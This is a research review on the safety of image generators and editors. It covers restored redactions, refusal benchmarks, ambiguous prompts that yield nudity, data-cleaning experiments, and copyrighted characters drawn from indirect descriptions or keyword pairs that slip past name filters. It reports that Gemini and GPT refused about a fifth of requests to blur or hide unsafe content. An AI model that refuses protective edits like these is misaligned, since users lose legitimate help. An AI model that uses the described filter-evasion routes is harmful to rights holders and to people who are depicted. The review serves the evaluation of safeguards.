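Suppose one user uploads a dark snapshot and asks for more light, another uploads a photograph with a black box over the face and asks for the face, and both receive identical pictures. A checker that receives only the finished picture must give both the same verdict, no matter how good it is. If it passes both, it lets an undone redaction through, and if it blocks both, it wrongly blocks the first user. The only difference is in what the users uploaded, so the checker has to compare the output with the input.

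Such a comparison could begin by searching the upload for a face covered by a solid rectangle, a blur or a mosaic. The program would then run a face detector on the same place in the output. If it detects a clear face there, the edit has removed the covering. A service that applied the mask itself already has its location. If someone else redacted the picture, the service has to find the covering first, and if the generator has cropped or redrawn the scene, it also has to line up the two pictures.

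Some legitimate edits would still be blocked. A person repairing an old family photograph may want a face in place of an ink stain, and that edit looks much like an undone redaction. Comparing the two pictures can show that a covering was removed, but not whether it protected anyone. For well-known releases, a service could keep a list of the redacted photographs and refuse to uncover those.

Input moderation could also have stopped many of Grok's 27 images, since the users asked plainly for what they wanted. Comparing output with input matters more when the instruction is innocent, as when someone uploads a redacted photograph and asks only for better image quality. Inpainting models tend to draw objects unobstructed, so an editing program might replace the redaction box with a face that nobody requested.

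### Innocent instructions and unsafe pictures

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much editing services take the uploaded picture into account. Its test, EditSafetyBench, combines each of 660 images with nine instructions, for a total of 5,940 pairs. Half the images were safe and half were unsafe, spread evenly over 11 categories such as violence, hate and sexual content. Three instructions were neutral requests to improve the picture's quality, adjust its brightness or crop it. Three asked the system to obscure sensitive content or make the picture safer. The other three were harmful, such as a request to make unsafe content more prominent.

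The researchers sent every pair to four systems: Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image ("Gemini" below), OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini ("GPT" below), and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen image editor. One Qwen version was the company's online service, and the other was an openly available model that the researchers ran themselves. The table shows the percentage of requests each system blocked, calculated from the published rates at which it allowed them.

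| Instruction | Image | Gemini | GPT | Qwen online | Qwen run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Safe | 10.6 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Neutral | Unsafe | 24.2 | 22.4 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Obscuring | Safe | 11.2 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Obscuring | Unsafe | 20.2 | 20.5 | 11.0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Safe | 86.9 | 81.5 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Unsafe | 87.3 | 81.7 | 12.3 | 0 |

Gemini and GPT both reacted to unsafe pictures, but much less than to harmful instructions. Across safe and unsafe pictures combined, Gemini blocked 87.1 percent of the harmful instructions and GPT blocked 81.6 percent. Whether the picture was safe made almost no difference to these rates. When the instruction was neutral and the picture was unsafe, Gemini blocked 24.2 percent of requests and GPT blocked 22.4 percent, which was about 14 and 16 points more than when the picture was safe.

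Some of that gap is defensible. Brightening a violent photograph adds no violence to it, and a journalist might have good reason to do it. Yang and colleagues count refusing such edits as a success, reasoning that a better version of an unsafe picture may spread further, but they accept that this is debatable.

The high block rates for harmful instructions also don't prove that a prompt filter was responsible. An output check could have blocked the edits instead, since adding unsafe content to a safe photograph produces an unsafe one. The test records only whether an edited picture came back. One result does suggest that the wording of the instruction matters. GPT refused one harmful instruction every time but allowed another in 33 percent of cases, although a text moderation tool had given both the same score. The researchers suspect that single words such as "inappropriate" trigger a refusal.

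Sexual content was the main exception. Across all nine instructions, GPT allowed 60.4 percent of edits to the safe images in this category and 14.8 percent of edits to the unsafe ones. For hate, the figures were 65.9 and 68.1 percent, so GPT allowed edits to unsafe images slightly more often. Developers have worked on nudity classifiers for more than a decade, which probably explains the difference. Hate is harder to detect because a symbol's meaning can depend on its setting. Results also differed between systems, with GPT allowing 70.4 percent of edits to unsafe political images and Gemini allowing 34.8 percent.

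Safe pictures on a risky theme caused refusals as well. On 200 everyday photographs from another collection, Gemini blocked 3.6 percent of the neutral and obscuring edits and GPT 0.7 percent. On the safe images in the main test, the rates in the table average 10.9 and 7.0 percent. (The paper compares the everyday photographs with higher figures, 14.0 and 11.5 percent, but those also include obscuring edits to unsafe images.)

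EditSafetyBench measured whether systems allowed an edit, not how harmful the output was. A system that allowed an edit may have returned a harmless picture. None of the nine instructions asked a system to restore a covered face, so the results can't show how often these systems would undo a redaction. EditSafetyBench also did not test ChatGPT Images 2.5, which checks the picture and prompt together.

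The models' refusals to obscure content are the hardest to justify. Gemini and GPT each refused about a fifth of the requests to blur, hide or tone down something in an unsafe picture. Yang and colleagues argue that a system should ideally allow these edits because they reduce the risk. A user who asks to cover a victim's face before sharing a photograph is trying to protect the victim, as the Justice Department was when it added the black boxes.

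## Ordinary prompts that produce sexual or violent images

Users who asked Grok for the faces behind black boxes stated what they wanted, but a generator can also produce a prohibited picture when the user hasn't asked for one. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) gave Stable Diffusion prompts made of a nationality and the word "body", such as "nigerian body". They chose this wording because it is ambiguous. A web search for such a phrase might return comparisons of average body shapes, lightly dressed people or a national flag.

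The researchers generated 100 pictures for each of 50 countries and used an automatic detector to count those with explicit nudity. On average, 35 percent of a country's pictures contained it, but for Japan over 75 percent did. Prompts for countries in Europe, Asia and Oceania produced far more nudity than those for countries in Africa and the Americas.

This is a nearly pure example of route (c). The prompt "japanese body" doesn't mention nudity, though a careful reader could guess that a nude image might follow.

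### How harmless words become associated with nudity

Stable Diffusion's training data included more than 2.3 billion pictures with English captions, collected from the web. LAION, the organisation that compiled the data, had labelled pictures that might be inappropriate, but neither it nor Stable Diffusion's developers removed them. When Schramowski and colleagues searched this data for the 100 pictures closest to "japanese body", 90 percent showed explicit nudity. The average across the 50 countries they tested was 22 percent. The researchers trace the difference to a long-standing sexual stereotype of Asian women on the English-speaking web.

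With the birthday cake, the generative prior set the odds. Here, the words themselves favour one kind of picture, because they appeared with it so often in training. Suppose that 5 percent of the training pictures of people show nudity, and that a certain phrase is 50 times as common in the captions of those pictures as in the captions of the rest. The odds of a nude picture are then

50 × (5 / 95) = 2.6 to 1

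That is a 72 percent chance from a phrase that contains no sexual word. Guidance raises the 50 to a higher power, and if that power is 1.5, the chance becomes 95 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how a setting that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely can also strengthen an association the user never intended.

Banning the phrase would wrongly block some requests, as with "birthday cake", and would block requests about Japan while allowing the same requests about Nigeria.

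### Early tests and a complaint about a commercial product

Schramowski and colleagues also published I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that real people had written for image generators. The prompts cover themes such as nudity and violence. Some clearly imply such content and others don't mention it, but Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate pictures from both kinds.

A year later, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unsafe Diffusion*, tested four open models on four sets of prompts. They expected three sets to cause harm: toxic posts from the forum 4chan, prompts from a public gallery of generated pictures, and prompts they built from templates. The fourth, for comparison, was ordinary captions of common objects. Across all models and prompts, 14.56 percent of the pictures were unsafe, and for Stable Diffusion 18.92 percent were. These averages mix harmful prompts with harmless ones, so they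 give little indication of how often an ordinary caption produces an unsafe picture. Qu and colleagues estimated that 3.46 to 5.80 percent of the models' training pictures were unsafe, which they named as the root cause.

Both studies used open models. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Shane Jones, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about a commercial product, Copilot Designer, which used OpenAI's DALL·E 3. According to his letter, the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced pictures that included a sexualised woman. CNBC reported that Microsoft blocked several other troublesome prompts within days, including "pro choice". The complaint gives examples but no rates, so it can't show how common such pictures were, but it suggests that the problem could persist despite a large company's safeguards.

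### Training the same model on cleaner and dirtier data

If unsafe training pictures are the root cause, removing them should solve the problem. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Safe Dose* by training the same image generator seven times, changing only the training pictures. The original set had 7.94 million pictures, all made by other AI models. An automatic judge called LlavaGuard classified 96,000 of them, or 1.2 percent, as unsafe. The other six sets were one without the unsafe pictures, two with extra copies of them, and three that were smaller than the original.

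Each finished model generated pictures from 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, which were meant to draw out nine kinds of unsafe content. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of these pictures that LlavaGuard, also used here, classified as unsafe.

| Training pictures | Unsafe share of training pictures (%) | All prompts | Safe prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
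| About 8 million | 0 | 16.6 | 1.2 | 18.3 |
| About 8 million | 1.2 | 20.6 | 0.9 | 22.8 |
| About 8 million | 5.0 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 28.2 |
| About 8 million | 9.6 | 26.4 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| 1 million | 1.2 | 21.5 | 0.6 | 23.8 |
| 1 million | 9.6 | 26.2 | 1.5 | 29.0 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 23.5 | 1.4 | 26.0 |

More unsafe training pictures led to more unsafe output, but the effect levelled off. Raising the share of unsafe pictures from 5 to 9.6 percent increased the rate of unsafe output by less than one percentage point. The absolute rates were different with three other judges, built by other developers, but the pattern was the same.

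The share of unsafe pictures in the training set mattered more than their number. The original set and the 1-million-picture set with 9.6 percent unsafe pictures both contained the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, but the model trained on the original set produced unsafe output 20.6 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the model trained on the 1-million set. A larger share also means that the model sees unsafe pictures more often during training. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained another model on a set with 0.6 percent unsafe pictures and then doubled its training time. Its rate of unsafe output rose only from 18.4 to 18.8 percent. They ran this test only once, but it supports their view that the share itself matters.

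Some kinds of unsafe content also carried over from the training pictures to the output more than others. Weapons made up 37.5 percent of the unsafe training pictures and nudity 27.9 percent, but including the unsafe pictures at their original share of 1.2 percent raised weapons output by only 0.8 points and nudity output by 1.8. The researchers found no significant relationship between the share of unsafe training pictures and the output of hate or self-harm content. Whether a picture is hateful often depends on how its parts are combined, and a model can learn the parts from harmless pictures.

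### Safe prompts in the same experiment

The column for safe prompts bears most directly on ordinary users. For all seven models, the judge flagged pictures from about 1 percent of these prompts as unsafe, and cleaning the training data made no measurable difference. Friedrich and colleagues regard 1 percent as the judge's error rate. If they are right, the true rate could be much lower, and a test with 1,000 safe prompts could not distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in a million.

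The difference between this result and the 35 percent in the nationality test may come from the prompts. Schramowski and colleagues deliberately looked for an ambiguous phrase with a strong association, while a broad sample of safe prompts may contain few or none. The two results are consistent if most ordinary prompts are nearly harmless but a few phrases produce prohibited pictures most of the time, because an average over all safe prompts would hide those phrases.

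The adversarial prompts are weaker evidence about route (c), because many of them ask for unsafe content in some form. But they show how much chance affects whether a prompt produces an unsafe picture. The researchers ran 256 prompts from the full test set 16 times each through the model trained without unsafe pictures. Fifty-seven percent of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture, 2 percent did so every time, and 40 percent did so only sometimes. Whether a prompt filter blocks or allows a prompt in that last group, it will be wrong for some of the pictures.

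### What remained at zero percent

The model trained on no unsafe pictures still produced unsafe output 16.6 percent of the time. Friedrich and colleagues tested several explanations for this remaining unsafe output.

LlavaGuard might have missed unsafe pictures, so the researchers kept only pictures that all four judges rated safe, which removed another 14.7 percent of the set. The rate fell only to 13.6 percent. That drop may be partly due to chance, because repeating the original 0 percent training with five different random seeds gave average rates from 14.5 to 19.3 percent.

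The floor might also have come from the AI-generated training pictures, but training on 1.5 million real web pictures, filtered the same way, raised the rate to 23.1 percent.

A third possibility was the text encoder, which had learned from its own web data before the experiment and might have brought in unsafe associations. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues blamed the encoder for the floor. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to unlearn unsafe content, lowered the rate by seven points to 9.6 percent. The ordinary version of the same encoder gave 14.7 percent, so about five of those points came from the safety training.

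But a test added in the revised paper suggests a different cause. The researchers measured the average difference between the encoder's output for unsafe and safe prompts, then removed it from the encoded prompts. The rate went from 15.6 to 16.8 percent, a change within the margin of error. They now conclude that the generator itself can probably combine safe parts into unsafe pictures, just as a model that has seen cakes and candles only in separate pictures can still put candles on a cake.

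The conclusion rests on ruling out other explanations, and no experiment shows the composing directly. The encoder test removed only one simple pattern, so more complicated associations could remain. Still, image generators are made to compose, so a developer could hardly remove that ability without ruining the product.

### What cleaning the training data achieves

Cleaning the training data is worth doing. It caused no measurable loss of picture quality, and removing a given share of the unsafe pictures worked about as well with 1 million pictures as with 8 million. The size of the benefit depends on how much of the data was unsafe before cleaning. Friedrich and colleagues report that unsafe output on adversarial prompts fell by about 10 points, from 28.2 to 18.3 percent, but the 28.2 percent comes from a set to which they had added copies of unsafe pictures. Cleaning the original set reduced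 unsafe output by 4.5 points, or about a fifth. The 10-point drop may be a better estimate for models trained on data like that in *Unsafe Diffusion*, although Qu and colleagues used a different classifier for their estimate.

Later training can undo much of the benefit. Developers often finish a model by training it on a small set of attractive pictures. When the researchers did this with about 3,100 pictures that all four judges considered safe, the cleanest model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent, higher than the original model's rate before the extra training. The other models got worse too, so the cleanest one kept some of its advantage. Unsafe rates may have risen because the extra training made the models more capable and their pictures, including the unsafe ones, more realistic.

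Newer models may have the same problem. Friedrich and colleagues ran their prompts through 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year. Hate and self-harm rose fastest, while nudity stayed roughly level. This may be because developers mainly remove nudity from their training data. Better models may also be better at drawing what an adversarial prompt describes.

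### Steering the picture and repairing it afterwards

Safe Latent Diffusion, the method after which Schramowski and colleagues named their paper, leaves the training data alone and changes how the picture forms. The operator writes a list S of unwanted concepts, such as "violence" and "nudity". At each step the network estimates the noise in the unfinished picture z three times: with no text, with the prompt p, and with the list S. The program combines the estimates as

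ε(z) + s · [ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ], where γ = μ · [ε(z, S) − ε(z)]

Here, s is the guidance scale. Without γ, this is ordinary guidance towards the prompt. Subtracting γ also pushes the picture away from the listed concepts. The factor μ is zero wherever the estimate for the prompt exceeds the estimate for the list by more than a small threshold, which limits this push to the parts of the picture that seem to be heading towards those concepts. The push can also start a few steps late to preserve the overall composition. At a strong setting, the method counteracted the bias in the nationality test.

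The method needs no extra training because it relies on what the model has already learned about nudity and violence. It could therefore be less useful for a model trained on very clean data, which would have learned less about what to avoid but might still be able to compose such images.

In *SafeEditor*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repair the picture after it is generated. In one example, which resembles the nationality test, a short prompt that again combined "japanese" and "body" led Stable Diffusion 3.5, a much newer model, to draw a nude figure. They argue that prompt filters and prompt rewriting could miss this case and that only a method applied after generation can deal with it. That claim is too strong, since steering can act during generation and an operator who had read the 2022 paper could have banned the phrase. But both remedies require someone to anticipate the problem,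 while a check of the finished picture only has to recognise nudity.

SafeEditor is a single model that can read and edit pictures and write text. It receives the prompt and the finished picture, writes an assessment based on a content policy, and either accepts the picture or produces an edited version. It then assesses any edit the same way. In the example, it added clothes to the figure and accepted the result. The repeated check matters because the editor, like the original generator, has to generate new content to replace what it removes.

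To train it, the researchers had Stable Diffusion 3.5 generate pictures from 27,253 prompts, 5,500 of them safe. GPT-4o checked each picture and, if it found a problem, changed the prompt slightly. Stable Diffusion then generated a new picture, and the cycle repeated for up to four rounds.

The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and about 4,900 prompts, nearly all of them from I2P. GPT-4o judged 85.26 percent of the original pictures safe, and 94.35 percent after SafeEditor's repairs. PromptGuard, which modifies the prompt before generation, reached 96.92 percent, but its pictures matched the users' requests much less well. It lowered the score on a standard measure of how well pictures match their prompts from 33.57 to 25.06, while SafeEditor lowered it only to 32.55.

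These results probably overstate how well SafeEditor works, because it was trained on judgements from GPT-4o, which also scored its outputs. Zhang and colleagues describe the I2P prompts as malicious, whereas Schramowski and colleagues stress that some look harmless. An average over the whole set therefore doesn't show how well the repair works for the harmless-looking ones.

The researchers also compared how often the systems wrongly blocked safe content. On I2P, the output filters ImageGuard and LLaVAGuard rejected 37.67 percent and 16.93 percent of the safe pictures, while SafeEditor rejected 0.35 percent. However, the comparison counts a safe picture as rejected by SafeEditor only if the model still hasn't accepted it after three rounds of editing, so it leaves out safe pictures that the model changed needlessly and then accepted. GuardT2I, a prompt filter, had a wrongful-block rate of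 0.78 percent. A filter can get a low rate by blocking almost nothing, so the rate means little without the share of unsafe pictures that the filter catches.

### Pictures that an output check does not recognise

An output check can block a nude picture whatever the prompt was, but it works only for content it can recognise, and some pictures are harmful only to people who know what they mean.

*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) collects 10,709 prompts for scenes that look ordinary in most of the world but are offensive or threatening in one region. Examples include a name written in a colour of ink that marks the dead and a row of digits that stands for a censored date. At least two independent sources document each meaning, and a native speaker from the region confirmed that each prompt was harmful there. The benchmark also includes 2,648 control prompts, whose harm people can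 recognise without local knowledge.

These prompts already contain the harmful element, so the generator doesn't have to add it. The test therefore evaluates the checks and provides no evidence about the generative prior.

The researchers ran some of the prompts through five open generators, four versions of Stable Diffusion and one of FLUX, each with a prompt filter and an image filter. On average, 96.3 percent of the culture-specific prompts passed both filters, compared with 88 percent of the controls, whose rate ranged from 83.6 to 90.7 percent depending on the generator. The filters missed the great majority of harmful prompts of both kinds, so missing cultural knowledge accounts for only about eight percentage points of the failure.

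The image filter explains much of this. In a separate test with Stable Diffusion 1.4, its built-in checker passed 93.3 percent of the pictures generated from an established set of harmful prompts, but only 35.8 percent of those from the set's sexual prompts. Jang and colleagues call it essentially a classifier of sexual content. Qu and colleagues had already built a better checker in 2023, and the share of unsafe pictures it caught was 26 points higher. But the wrongful blocks by ImageGuard and LLaVAGuard suggest that stricter checks can also block acceptable pictures.

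Better evidence for a cultural gap comes from Jang and colleagues, who had one language model rate the harmfulness of each described scene from 0 to 10, once with no cultural information and once in the role of an expert on the region in question. For the culture-specific prompts, the average rating was 6.92 without the information and 7.74 in the expert role. For the controls, the difference was only 0.02 points, so playing an expert did not simply make the model harsher. The gap is modest, partly because the instructions always named the type of harm to look for, which a check in ordinary use would not be told.

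More cultural information did not always help. For the East Asian prompts, the model gave an average of 7.45 with no cultural information, 7.67 with information about East Asia, and 7.16 with information about Europe. A service that wants its output check to catch such pictures therefore has to know where people will see them, which the picture itself may not show.

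## Copyrighted characters requested without their names

An image service that draws Mario, the plumber in Nintendo's video games, may be infringing Nintendo's copyright, even though hardly anyone would find the picture offensive. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a court in China has held an image service liable for generating the superhero Ultraman. In the researchers' tests, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named such characters but still drew some of them from descriptions that left out the name.

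A list of banned names is a poor match for copyright law, which protects the particular way an artist has drawn a plumber but not the idea of a plumber, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. A picture can therefore infringe copyright regardless of the words used to prompt it.

### Two words that produce Mario

He et al. chose 50 well-known characters from 18 studios and ran most of their tests on Playground v2.5, an open image model. They gave each picture two scores. For the first, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read pictures, identified any copyrighted character in the picture. Its answers matched the majority of six human judges on 82.5 percent of 200 pictures. The second score measured whether users still got the kind of thing they had asked for. Another model estimated the probability that the picture showed, for example,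 "a cartoon mouse" when the request was for Mickey Mouse. Without this score, a service could score perfectly by returning random pictures.

The model drew about 60 percent of the 50 characters when the prompt was the character's name, and about 48 percent when it was a 60-word description without the name. The wording of the description also affected the result. GPT-4 wrote 100 descriptions of each character, and the researchers ranked them by how close they were to the character's name in the model's text encoder. The closest descriptions produced 24 of the characters, and the most distant produced 16.

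Descriptions this long mostly belong to route (a), because anyone who knows the character could name it from the text. But He and colleagues also found that the prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. A careful reader would guess Mario too, but the user may have wanted any plumber, and the prompt mentions neither a red cap nor white gloves. Those details come from the generative prior, so this case is largely route (c).

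The pair of words is so effective because of the captions it appears in. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 training captions contain "plumber" and 2,000 of them belong to pictures of Mario. A model that had learned these proportions would generate Mario 2 percent of the time when prompted with "plumber". If only 1,000 captions contain both "plumber" and "videogame", and 950 of those belong to Mario, the chance rises to 95 percent when the prompt contains both words. A filter that examines words one at a time would find nothing wrong, because the strong association is with the pair.

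He and colleagues tested whether captions predict which words produce a character. GPT-4 suggested 50 keywords for each character. The researchers ranked them by closeness to the character's name in the text encoder, or by how often they appeared with the name in a large collection of text. They also had a language model choose the best keywords. In most cases, counting how often keywords and names appeared together in the captions of LAION, the web collection behind Stable Diffusion, worked best. Five keywords chosen this way produced about 20 of the 50 characters, almost as many as full descriptions did in the same test (21). Twenty keywords produced more than the descriptions. This is a correlation, since nobody retrained the model on different captions, but it is what we would expect if the model learned from captions to associate the keywords with the characters.

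Misspelling a name is an ineffective way to get around a filter. After the researchers changed one random letter in each name, the model drew only 8 of the 50 characters, and after three changes it drew only one.

Commercial services had the same weakness in 2024. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*, asked five people to judge pictures of six characters. Given only descriptions, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT produced a recognisable Spider-Man 83 percent of the time and a recognisable Mario 35 percent. Midjourney's rates ranged from 86 percent for Batman to 100 percent for Spider-Man. GPT-4 had written the descriptions to produce a similar character, so the rates apply to users who are trying to get one. Each rate is based on only 20 pictures.

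### What the rewriter leaves in the prompt

Instead of refusing a prompt that names Mario, a service can rewrite it. He et al. simulated this with GPT-4, using instructions that users had extracted from DALL·E. Under these instructions, the model must not name or describe a copyrighted character, even indirectly, and must substitute a different character with, for example, another colour or hairstyle.

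GPT-4 did not follow its instructions very well. In the paper's example, it turned "Mario" into a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red shirt, blue overalls and a red cap. It removed the name, which a list of names would catch, but described the features the generator needs to produce the character. *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (Chiba-Okabe and Su, 2024) uses the same instructions and gives an even clearer example, in which the rewritten prompt puts a white "M" on the hat. Its version of "Batman" keeps the bat emblem, the cape and the mask with pointed ears.

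Here the rewriter itself supplies most of the description, whereas in the birthday cake example it removed the candles and the prior put them back. Much of the failure therefore comes through route (a), and a better rewriter or a second filter on the rewritten prompt could prevent some of it. He et al. found that prompts that failed to keep the character out contained more of its top five LAION keywords on average than prompts that succeeded (0.67 versus 0.39), although both averages were low.

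Rewriting cut the number of characters in the pictures from 30 to 14 out of 50. To reduce it further, the researchers added negative prompts, which are texts that the generator steers away from. Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025) give the formula in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the wanted prompt p and once with the negative prompt n, and the program combines the estimates as

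ω · ε(z, p) + (1 − ω) · ε(z, n)

With the paper's setting of ω = 7.5, the result is 7.5 times the first estimate minus 6.5 times the second. Like Safe Latent Diffusion, this method acts during image generation.

Using the phrase "copyrighted character" as a negative prompt did not help, and the count stayed at 30. Using the character's own name lowered it to 24, and adding five LAION keywords to the name lowered it to 21. Combining prompt rewriting with a negative prompt of the name and ten keywords lowered it to 4.

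Sarna and colleagues, who work for the reinsurance company Munich Re, ran similar tests on the same 50 characters, using three other models and human judges. Their rewriter replaced each name with ten keywords, and their negative prompt was the name alone. The table shows the percentage of characters that appeared in each study.

| Measure | He and colleagues, one model (%) | Sarna and colleagues, three models (%) |
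|---|---|---|
| Name in the prompt, no protection | 61 | 66–78 |
| Name in the prompt, negative prompt | 41 | 12–44 |
| Rewritten prompt | 29 | 12–38 |
| Rewritten prompt, negative prompt | 9 | 4–10 |

In both studies, the combination worked much better than either measure alone, even though the models, judges and rewriters differed. The effect on users is less clear. In the first study, the score for giving users the kind of thing they had asked for rose from 0.75 to 0.81 with both measures. In the second, negative prompts sometimes produced a background with no character, which avoids infringement but is useless to the user.

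Sarna and colleagues also tested prompts that kept the character's name but requested an original design with different colours and clothing, "legally distinct" from copyrighted material. This lowered the infringement rate from 68 to 6 percent on Stable Diffusion 2, but only from 78 to 72 percent on the larger Stable Diffusion 3. They suspect that larger models have memorised the characters more thoroughly.

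All the good results with negative prompts depend on the service knowing which character to steer away from, and in both studies the researchers supplied the right name. That is easy when the user has typed "Mario", but when the user has typed only a description, a program must first identify the character. He et al. tested two programs for this on 200 descriptions of characters and 200 ordinary prompts. The better one, a language model, caught 94 percent of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the ordinary prompts.

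That is a good result for an input check, and wrongly flagging a prompt does little damage if it only adds a negative prompt rather than causing a refusal. But the test used descriptions of the characters, and He and colleagues report no separate figures for prompts as short as "videogame, plumber". A program that flagged every pair of words with a famous association would flag a lot of prompts.

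### The most typical of 20 pictures

Chiba-Okabe and Su base their method, which they call genericization, on the principle that copyright law protects unusual designs more strongly than common ones. They reason that if a generator could be made to return its most ordinary picture of a plumber, that picture would be less likely to infringe.

A language model first rewrites the user's prompt and then writes 20 variations of the result. The generator draws one picture for each, with a negative prompt, and the program returns the picture yᵢ with the lowest average distance from the others:

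(1 / 19) · Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over the other 19 pictures yⱼ

A model called CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the program compares the lists to measure the distance d. The method keeps one picture, unedited, and discards the other 19.

When prompted with names, Playground v2.5 drew 39 of the 50 characters without protection, 7 with rewriting and negative prompts, and 3 when genericization was added. When prompted with descriptions of about 50 words, it drew 13, 1 and 0. Genericization removed only a few more characters and required drawing 20 pictures for every one delivered. The protections also made the pictures match the details of the user's prompt less well. For prompts with names, the match score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.73 without protection to 0.55 with the first two measures and 0.50 with all three.

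Selecting the most typical of the 20 pictures helps only if few of them show the character. Chiba-Okabe and Su found that "an Italian plumber" tends to produce pictures that resemble Mario, and they warn that selecting the most typical picture from such a set can be counterproductive.

The program can return a copyrighted character even when most of the pictures don't show it. Suppose, using invented distances, that two pictures of Mario are 0.1 apart, two pictures of ordinary plumbers are 0.3 apart, and a Mario and an ordinary plumber are 0.5 apart. If 8 of the 20 pictures show Mario, each of them has an average distance of 0.35 from the rest, while each ordinary plumber has 0.38. The program returns a Mario because pictures of one character resemble each other more than pictures of a whole profession do. With 6 Marios, it would return an ordinary plumber. The weakness is general, because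 genericization removes what the generator rarely adds to a request and keeps what it usually adds, and in route (c) the generator often adds the prohibited content. The 20 different wordings are meant to reduce this risk by breaking up phrases strongly associated with that content.

### Fourteen systems in March 2026

The broadest recent test comes from Sony AI, whose parent company has its own characters to protect. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026), published in July, covers three open models and 11 commercial ones, all tested in March 2026. The commercial models included OpenAI's GPT Image 1, Google's Imagen 4 and Nano Banana, and Amazon's Titan Image G2, but not newer systems such as ChatGPT Images 2.5.

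The test covered 201 fictional characters, celebrities and company logos, with 1,809 prompts of five types. The two direct types gave the name, either alone or followed by a description. The three indirect types left the name out and gave a description of up to 30 words, a description of up to 60 words, or a list of up to 50 keywords. The language model Llama 3.1 wrote the descriptions and keywords, and another model, Qwen3-VL, judged whether the resulting pictures contained a recognisable character, person or logo.

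On average, about 50 percent of the direct prompts and 27 to 28 percent of the indirect ones produced something recognisable. These percentages include refused prompts, which count as producing nothing. The systems refused 7 to 8 percent of the indirect prompts on average, but refusal rates varied widely. The open models refused nothing, Stability AI's commercial models refused about 1 percent of all prompts, and Titan Image G2 refused about half.

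The report calls all such protections guardrails. They include name lists, prompt classifiers and prompt rewriting on the input side, and image classifiers on the output side. Companies disclose little about which they use. According to Hoag and colleagues, Google describes protections for celebrities on both sides, whereas OpenAI's documentation for DALL·E 3 mentions intellectual property only when describing changes to the prompt. The test could not distinguish input guardrails from output guardrails, because a service returns the same error code whether it has blocked the prompt or the finished picture.

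Titan Image G2, Amazon's Nova Canvas and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused about 80 percent of the direct prompts, and two to five times as many direct prompts as indirect ones. This suggests that they check prompts against lists of names. In these three systems, direct prompts were no more likely than indirect ones to produce something recognisable. But name lists cannot explain all of the refusals, because Titan Image G2 also refused 29 percent of the 30-word descriptions and 42 percent of the 60-word ones, which contained no names. The increase could come from a prompt classifier, which has more to recognise in a longer description, or from an image classifier, if the added detail leads the generator to draw a closer match.

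Nearly all the direct prompts that got through in these three systems asked for logos. The systems refused only 1 or 2 percent of logo prompts, so whatever mechanism they used for refusals, somebody had decided which kinds of content it would cover.

The true rates may well be lower than the published ones. On a separate set of 14,809 pictures, Qwen3-VL was right 67.7 percent of the time. Its published scores imply that it flagged nearly half of the pictures that people had marked as not showing the character, person or logo in question, though some of those pictures may have shown a different one. It did not flag pictures at that rate throughout the main test, where it flagged as few as 1 percent for some kinds of prompt.

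The indirect prompts also varied in quality. One description of Wonder Woman gave her golden hair, although her hair is black. One for Apple was barely indirect, mentioning a stylised fruit with a bite taken out of it and a technology company headquartered in California. Results also varied by category around the average of 27 to 28 percent. For 60-word descriptions, the figure was 48 percent for superheroes and villains and 8 percent for celebrities, whose descriptions would fit many people.

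### Spider-Man from openly licensed photographs

If training pictures of Spider-Man cause the problem, a developer could train a model without them. The developers of CommonCanvas came close to trying this when they used about 70 million pictures under Creative Commons licences, which allow others to reuse a work on certain conditions. The pictures lacked suitable captions, so a program generated captions for them, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024).

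In October 2026, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay showed in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that the image model CommonCanvas-XL-C still draws Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader, Iron Man and SpongeBob SquarePants. Their prompts named the characters, so a list of names would have blocked those prompts. The result raises the question of how the model learned what the characters look like.

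The simplest explanation is that the characters appeared in the training photographs. An open licence on a photograph of a child dressed as Spider-Man doesn't cover the costume's design, but the model is still trained on the costume. Bogen and colleagues had already warned that a developer who deleted every copyrighted image of Spider-Man might still keep pictures of people in Halloween costumes. Alkhatib and colleagues think it plausible that the model generalised from openly licensed pictures with some of the characters' features, and they print one picture from the dataset for each character. This seems to conflict with their statement that the training pictures contain no copyrighted imagery of these characters.

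*Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an attempt to build a model that had seen no art, and it gives an idea of how much slips into a collection of photographs. In a sample of 10,000 ordinary photographs, 315 contained some art, such as tapestries, logos or sculptures. After two rounds of automatic filtering, 72 remained. At that rate, 70 million photographs would include about 500,000 with artwork in them. The collections differ, and few of those works would be superheroes, but a model doesn't need many clear pictures of such a distinctive costume.

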